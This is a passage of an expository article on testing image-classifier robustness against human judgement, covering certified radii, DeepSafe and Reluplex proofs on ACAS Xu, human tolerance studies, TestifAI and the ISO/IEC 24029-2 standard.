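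These results do not show how often the classifiers disagree with people in everyday use, because the search looked for disagreement and kept the most extreme cases. Even if two classifiers agreed with people on 999 out of 1,000 photographs, a search could still fill an entire test with pictures like the remaining one.

The 17 robust classifiers that the search had not targeted provide a fairer comparison. Even the best of them agreed with individual people only 73.2% of the time, and their average was 67.3%, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. This shows that the mismatch is not limited to weaknesses the search found in four particular classifiers. These figures still do not measure agreement on ordinary pictures, because the selected pictures are ones that robust classifiers disagree about unusually often.

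In training, correcting the labels of slightly altered photographs may therefore leave larger mismatches elsewhere. A trainer could add pictures like these, labeled with people's votes, but Reznik and colleagues used the votes only to evaluate existing classifiers.

### When there is no old label to reuse

A picture from such a search has no seed, so somebody has to label it from scratch. The same problem arises whenever a program searches far beyond the examples people have labelled. Suppose a program searches an enormous number of proposed plans for the one that a network scores highest. The network might score nearly all ordinary plans correctly but overrate a few strange ones, which a stronger search is more likely to find. Adversarial training could fix these errors only if somebody supplied the correct scores. Reusing the score of a similar plan isn't safe, because a small difference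 can ruin a plan.

New labels are slow and expensive to collect, and people may get them wrong. Photographs of one animal, altered with the help of a robust network, have led people to see a chosen different animal, though they saw each picture for only a fraction of a second. Agreement is less reliable for plans, because everyone can approve a plan that turns out badly, whereas "deer" is the right human label for a picture that everyone calls a deer. Collecting more votes does not help when the same feature misleads every voter, and training on those votes would teach the network the same mistake. Giving people more time to examine a plan, or trying out part of it, could reveal some of these errors but would make each label even more expensive.

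## Mapping where the network can be relied on

Anyone who uses a network needs to know which inputs it handles correctly. A map of its reliable regions would show this, for instance how much fog a driving system can cope with. A robustness score doesn't, because it averages over many inputs. To draw such a map, a tester has to find where the network's answer stays the same and, separately, where people's answer stays the same.

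For a seed x, these two regions are

$$M(x) = \{x' : f(x') = f(x)\}, \qquad H(x) = \{x' : O(x') = O(x)\}$$

If the network classified the seed correctly, it is also correct wherever M(x) and H(x) overlap, which is the robust region. Inputs in H(x) but outside M(x) are genuine faults. Outside H(x), the seed's label no longer applies, so an unchanged answer is not evidence of reliability.

### Finding where the answer stays the same

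Sampling takes the least computation of the ways to explore M(x). If 1,000 random changes of some kind all leave the network's answer unchanged, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such changes would alter it. Samples near the edge of the region are the most useful, because larger changes are more likely to cause errors. When an image has many pixels, almost all of the region's volume is near the edge anyway. Downing and Bultan calculate in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* that for a picture of 784 pixels, about 86% of the volume within a distance of 4 from the seed is more than 3.99 away.

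Random samples can easily miss rare errors, which a gradient attack is much better at finding. A single error proves that the tested region extends beyond M(x). If the attack finds nothing, the region may still contain an error.

Only a proof can establish that every input in a region receives the same answer. A solver treats the network as a set of equations and checks whether any input in the region could receive a different one. Many networks consist largely of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. In a small region, many of these units' inputs stay on one side of zero, so the solver can replace the units with simple linear equations. A larger region leaves more units undetermined and can take far longer to check. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) describes existing proof methods as either incomplete, meaning that they fail to certify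 some safe regions, or hard to scale. Its method combines proof with a search for counterexamples, which may still find an error in a region that cannot be certified.

### What a certified radius covers

A radius r around an input x is certified when it has been proved that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance r of x. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks take five numbers, which describe the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. They return one of five instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

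With the five numbers rescaled, one certificate has its centre at (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) and a radius of 0.28. Distance here is the sum of the changes to all five numbers. The certificate therefore covers a change of 0.28 to one number, or a change of 0.056 to each of the five, but not a change of 0.15 to each of two. For every input it covers, the network outputs "clear of conflict".

The radius is a lower limit, since the network may keep its answer much further out. It applies only to one centre and one way of measuring distance. Moving a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change a large share of its colour values, so the shifted picture may be outside a small certified radius even though people would hardly notice the difference. The proof also does not show that the answer is right, since the certified digit classifier disagreed with people.

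### Inferring regions from labelled data

Testers usually choose the radius themselves. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) instead uses labelled data to infer where the correct answer is likely to stay the same, then checks whether the network's answer also stays the same there.

The method begins with k-means clustering, which divides data points into k groups around k centres. At first, k is the number of labels. The program then keeps splitting any group that contains more than one label until every group has only one. In an illustration with stars and circles, two mixed groups become five unmixed ones.

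Each group defines a region around its centre. The edges may be close to another class, so the program shrinks the radius from the distance of the furthest member to the average distance of all members. It then ranks the regions by density, the number of members divided by the radius, and checks the densest ones.

For a region with centre c, radius r and label l, a solver called Reluplex looks for an input x that satisfies

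$$\|x-c\|_1 \le r \quad\text{and}\quad s_{l'}(x) \ge s_l(x)$$

where s is the network's confidence in a label and l′ is a wrong label. If no such input exists for any wrong label, the network gives the whole region the label l. If the solver can rule out only some wrong labels, the result may still be useful. A driving system might tolerate a green traffic light being mistaken for yellow, provided that it never mistakes red for green.

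Gopinath and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network, for which they had 2,662,704 labelled inputs. Clustering produced 7,100 groups with more than one member, and they ran Reluplex for up to 12 hours on each of the 40 densest. It proved 18 regions completely safe and another nine safe against some wrong labels. Its results were inconclusive for three regions, and it found possible errors in six. These figures account for only 36 of the 40 regions.

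The network's developers then helped decide which possible errors were valid. They wanted errors in which the other aircraft's heading and both speeds matched those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. With this restriction, two of the six regions had no errors left. The developers confirmed errors in the others, but considered them borderline cases of little importance. Engineers who knew what the system should do made these judgements, because nobody can recognise the right instruction just by looking at five numbers.

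On handwritten digits, the method found errors in all ten regions it checked. In eight, Reluplex found errors for every wrong digit, and in the other two, for all but one.

The proof guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same throughout a safe region, although the 2018 version by Gopinath and colleagues describes every input there as guaranteed to be classified correctly. Correctness depends on the assumption that the true label is also the same throughout the region, and they acknowledge that unrepresentative data could make this false. The proof for ACAS Xu also covers less than the region suggested by the clustering. They formed the groups using Euclidean distance, but Reluplex could handle only the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. With five inputs, the region it checked fills about 5% of the Euclidean ball with the same radius.

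Păsăreanu and colleagues later reported proofs for 177 ACAS Xu regions, 125 of them completely safe and 52 safe against particular wrong labels. They explain how to use such a map with the example of a car that must stop within three seconds of seeing a red light. Engineers can prove that the car stops in time whenever the network reports "red", and separately that the network reports "red" for every picture in certain regions. For pictures outside those regions, a monitor has to switch the car to a safe fallback. The argument works only if every picture in the regions shows a red light, which the solver cannot check.

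### Setting aside zones where labels conflict

Downing and Bultan point out that building regions from clusters scales poorly even to handwritten digits. Their method uses the same radius around many labelled seeds and discards apparent errors wherever regions with different labels overlap. For example, suppose the radius is 10 and two seeds, a 3 and an 8, are 15 units apart. An altered picture 10 units from the 3 and 9 from the 8 belongs to both regions. If the network classifies it as an 8, it is unclear from the seeds whether that is wrong, so the method does not count it as a fault.

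The program samples points at the edge of each region and moves any impossible pixel value to the nearest possible one. It then runs the network on these points and checks each apparent error for a conflict. The table shows what it found in 20 minutes on each network.

| Network and data | Radius | Apparent errors | In a conflict zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, handwritten digits | 11 | 15,573 | 279 (1.8%) |
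| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 11 | 12,098 | 342 (2.8%) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 5,158 | 184 (3.6%) |

Downing and Bultan count all the remaining errors as real faults, but did not ask people to label the pictures. The CIFAR-10 radius is equivalent to moving every colour value by about 63 of its 255 steps, and people may not recognise some pictures with that much noise. Downing and Bultan accept that digits become hard to identify beyond some radius, and show a few examples that are still legible at a radius of 9.5, but the errors in the table come from a radius of 11.

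A conflict zone also depends on which labelled pictures are available. If someone redraws a 3 as an 8, but the dataset has no 8 within the radius, the program will not detect the conflict. It can also discard a real fault if a slightly noisy but obvious 3 is within the radius of some 8. The method needs few resources and sensibly leaves some cases undecided, but the low percentages in the table do not show that the other 96% to 98% of errors are valid.

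### Measuring the range people tolerate

A more direct way to map H(x) is to ask people how much change they can cope with. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned the answers into a requirement for networks. They measured the strength of a change by how much visual information it removes, on a 0-to-1 scale like the one Shen and colleagues later used.

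Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change to ImageNet photographs, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures and its original. The researchers sorted the answers by the strength of the change and set the limit of what people tolerate at the point where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. They repeated the experiment with four kinds of change to CIFAR-10 pictures. The table gives some of the limits.

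| Change | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | Not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | Not tested |

A change of 0.7 is therefore well within the limit for blur but beyond it for colour jitter, so no single limit on this scale works for every kind of change. The limits also depend on the pictures. People tolerated less frost and compression on CIFAR-10 pictures, which are already blurry. Within ImageNet, however, two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, gave results similar to the full set, so testers can probably reuse a limit for other pictures of the same kind. A limit from a small study may be too generous, because the study can miss a modest fall in accuracy.

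Hu and colleagues' main requirement is that a network's average accuracy on altered pictures within the human limit must be at least as high as on the originals. They also define a version that needs no labels, which checks whether the network gives each altered picture the same answer as its original. This version has its own human limit, which for frost on ImageNet photographs was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for accuracy. A network can pass this second test by being consistently wrong, so the test shows only where the network's answers stay the same.

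None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For some, the shortfall was clearly large. One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. For others, the result was less conclusive. With noise added, the accuracy of a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, it needed

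$$0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61 \le 0$$

but the left side is about 1.45. The network had not shown that it met the requirement, but the data were also compatible with no fall at all.

The requirement is about averages, so a network that met it would not necessarily be reliable on every picture within the limit. It could fail on some pictures that everyone recognises if it did well enough on others.

Shen and colleagues, whose team included many of the same people, extended this work to the full range of strengths. ImageNet-C, a popular benchmark, alters pictures at five fixed strengths. For Gaussian blur, these covered only 56% of the range, while the team's own test set covered 97%. No network they tested matched people's accuracy over the whole range for any kind of change. With Gaussian noise, however, the three best networks did better than people at strengths above 0.85. A map based on human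 tolerance would not require a network to work at those strengths, though it may still do so.

They also found a way to run fewer human studies. The curves for people's accuracy were similar across four kinds of noise, and so were those for five kinds of blur, so testers may be able to reuse one curve within each group. To find such groups, they propose asking people whether two pictures have undergone the same kind of change. This took about 5 minutes, compared with more than 5 hours for the full experiment. The network still needs a separate test for each kind of change, because networks responded differently to Gaussian and uniform noise even though people did not.

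This scale of visual information does not work for changes such as rotation. Other measures may not help either, since *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) found that none of the measures it tested matched people's tolerance for shifts, rotations and colour changes. A tester can instead plot people's answers against the angle of rotation.

### Several changes at once

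In use, a picture may be dark, blurred and badly compressed at the same time. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) maps combinations of changes. Four kinds of change with six levels each, including "none", give 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. The paper's program, TestifAI, tests the network on the 171 settings that use at most two kinds of change and predicts its accuracy on the other 1,125.

If the changes acted independently, multiplying the network's accuracy under each one would predict its accuracy under all of them. A network that gets 90%, 80% and 70% of pictures right under three separate changes would get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, right under all three. Since changes often interact, TestifAI instead makes the prediction with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, trained on measured results. Across five tasks, Arif and colleagues report an overall error of less than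 7%. On one task, the error reached 10.9 percentage points in the region where three changes were all fairly strong, which contained no measured settings.

The resulting map shows the network's accuracy but not whether people can still recognise the pictures. Arif and colleagues use the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) to assess this. KID compares a whole set of altered pictures with unaltered ones, using features from a neural network. They measured it at all 1,296 settings for each of the four image tasks, so a user can check the network's accuracy only at settings where the KID is below a chosen value.

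On one dataset, pictures with a KID of up to about 0.06 generally looked acceptable to Arif and colleagues. Adding up a setting's levels is a poor guide to acceptability, because two settings that both totalled 10 had KIDs of 0.043 and 0.088, and they judged only the first likely to be acceptable. On another dataset, KID was also unreliable, because settings with the same KID produced both identifiable and unidentifiable pictures. Near the boundary, some pictures with a higher KID were easier to identify than others with a lower one.

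Autoencoder validators have the same weakness, since they also measure how unusual a picture is rather than what people see in it. KID also describes a whole set, so it can't show which pictures have become unreadable. TestifAI can predict KID for settings it has not measured, but on two of the five tasks its predicted quality scores were off by about 0.1 on average, which would make a threshold of 0.06 useless. Arif and colleagues judged the examples themselves, without a panel, so a user who needs a dependable boundary should ask people about settings on both sides of it.

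TestifAI also measures average accuracy, not worst-case accuracy, and is not designed for gradient attacks. Arif and colleagues suggest using it to find regions worth examining and checking selected ones with a proof method.

### A map for increasing blur

This invented example combines the two kinds of evidence. A tester blurs one photograph of a horse at seven levels and shows each version to 100 different people, who can answer "cannot tell". The network answers once at each level.

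The tester chooses a cut-off, such as 70%, and applies the interval rule described earlier for votes. At levels where the whole 95% interval is above the cut-off, the network is required to output "horse" too. At levels where the whole interval is below the cut-off, it is not required to. The remaining levels are undecided.

| Blur | People who say "horse" (95% interval) | Network | Map at 50% | Map at 70% | Map at 90% |
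|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% (95–100%) | Horse | Required, met | Required, met | Required, met |
| 2 | 97% (92–99%) | Horse | Required, met | Required, met | Required, met |
| 3 | 94% (88–97%) | Horse | Required, met | Required, met | Undecided |
| 4 | 85% (77–91%) | Dog | Required, failed | Required, failed | Undecided |
| 5 | 72% (63–80%) | Dog | Required, failed | Undecided | Not required |
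| 6 | 55% (45–64%) | Horse | Undecided | Not required | Not required |
| 7 | 30% (22–40%) | Dog | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The network's answers are the same in all three maps, but it has two faults at a cut-off of 50%, one at 70% and none at 90%. A developer who reported only the 90% map could truthfully say that the network met every requirement. The tester should therefore choose the cut-off before seeing the network's answers, or publish all three maps.

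More votes could settle some of the undecided levels. At level 5, if the share stayed at 72%, the tester would need about 2,000 people to show that it was above 70%. That is hardly worth paying for, so it is more sensible to leave the level undecided. At level 6, the network answers "horse" after failing at levels 4 and 5, but people are so divided that this correct-looking answer is no reason to extend the reliable region.

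The map also leaves out the levels between those tested. The network could fail at a blur of 2.5 even though it succeeds at 2 and 3. A proof that the network succeeds at every blur from 0 to 3 would rule out such failures. For people, the tester would have to assume that the share saying "horse" falls steadily between the levels, which is reasonable for blur but less so for changes that can create new shapes.

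### What the international standard asks

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is the international standard for proving robustness. It defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, described by attributes of the environment. For a system that detects faces, the attributes might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and a requirement that more than 70% of the face is visible. These limits are useful because an engineer can check whether a camera image meets them.

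The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes local from global robustness. A local property applies to changes around one test input. In the standard's example, a picture of a car must keep the label "car" when rotated by up to 5 degrees. ISO/IEC notes that this guarantee does not extend to other pictures in the dataset. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Such properties are easier to specify for collision avoidance, where each input number has a meaning, than for images, where the inputs are individual pixels.

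The definition of a domain does not require anyone to check that people would give every input in a region the same label. In a draft of the next part of the standard, ISO/IEC similarly defines stability as producing the same output under "specified perturbations", so the result depends on who specifies them and how. Nearly everyone would agree that a car rotated by 5 degrees is still a car. But requiring stability under rotations of up to 180 degrees would be wrong for handwritten digits, because the network would have to call an upside-down 6 a 6 when people read it as a 9.
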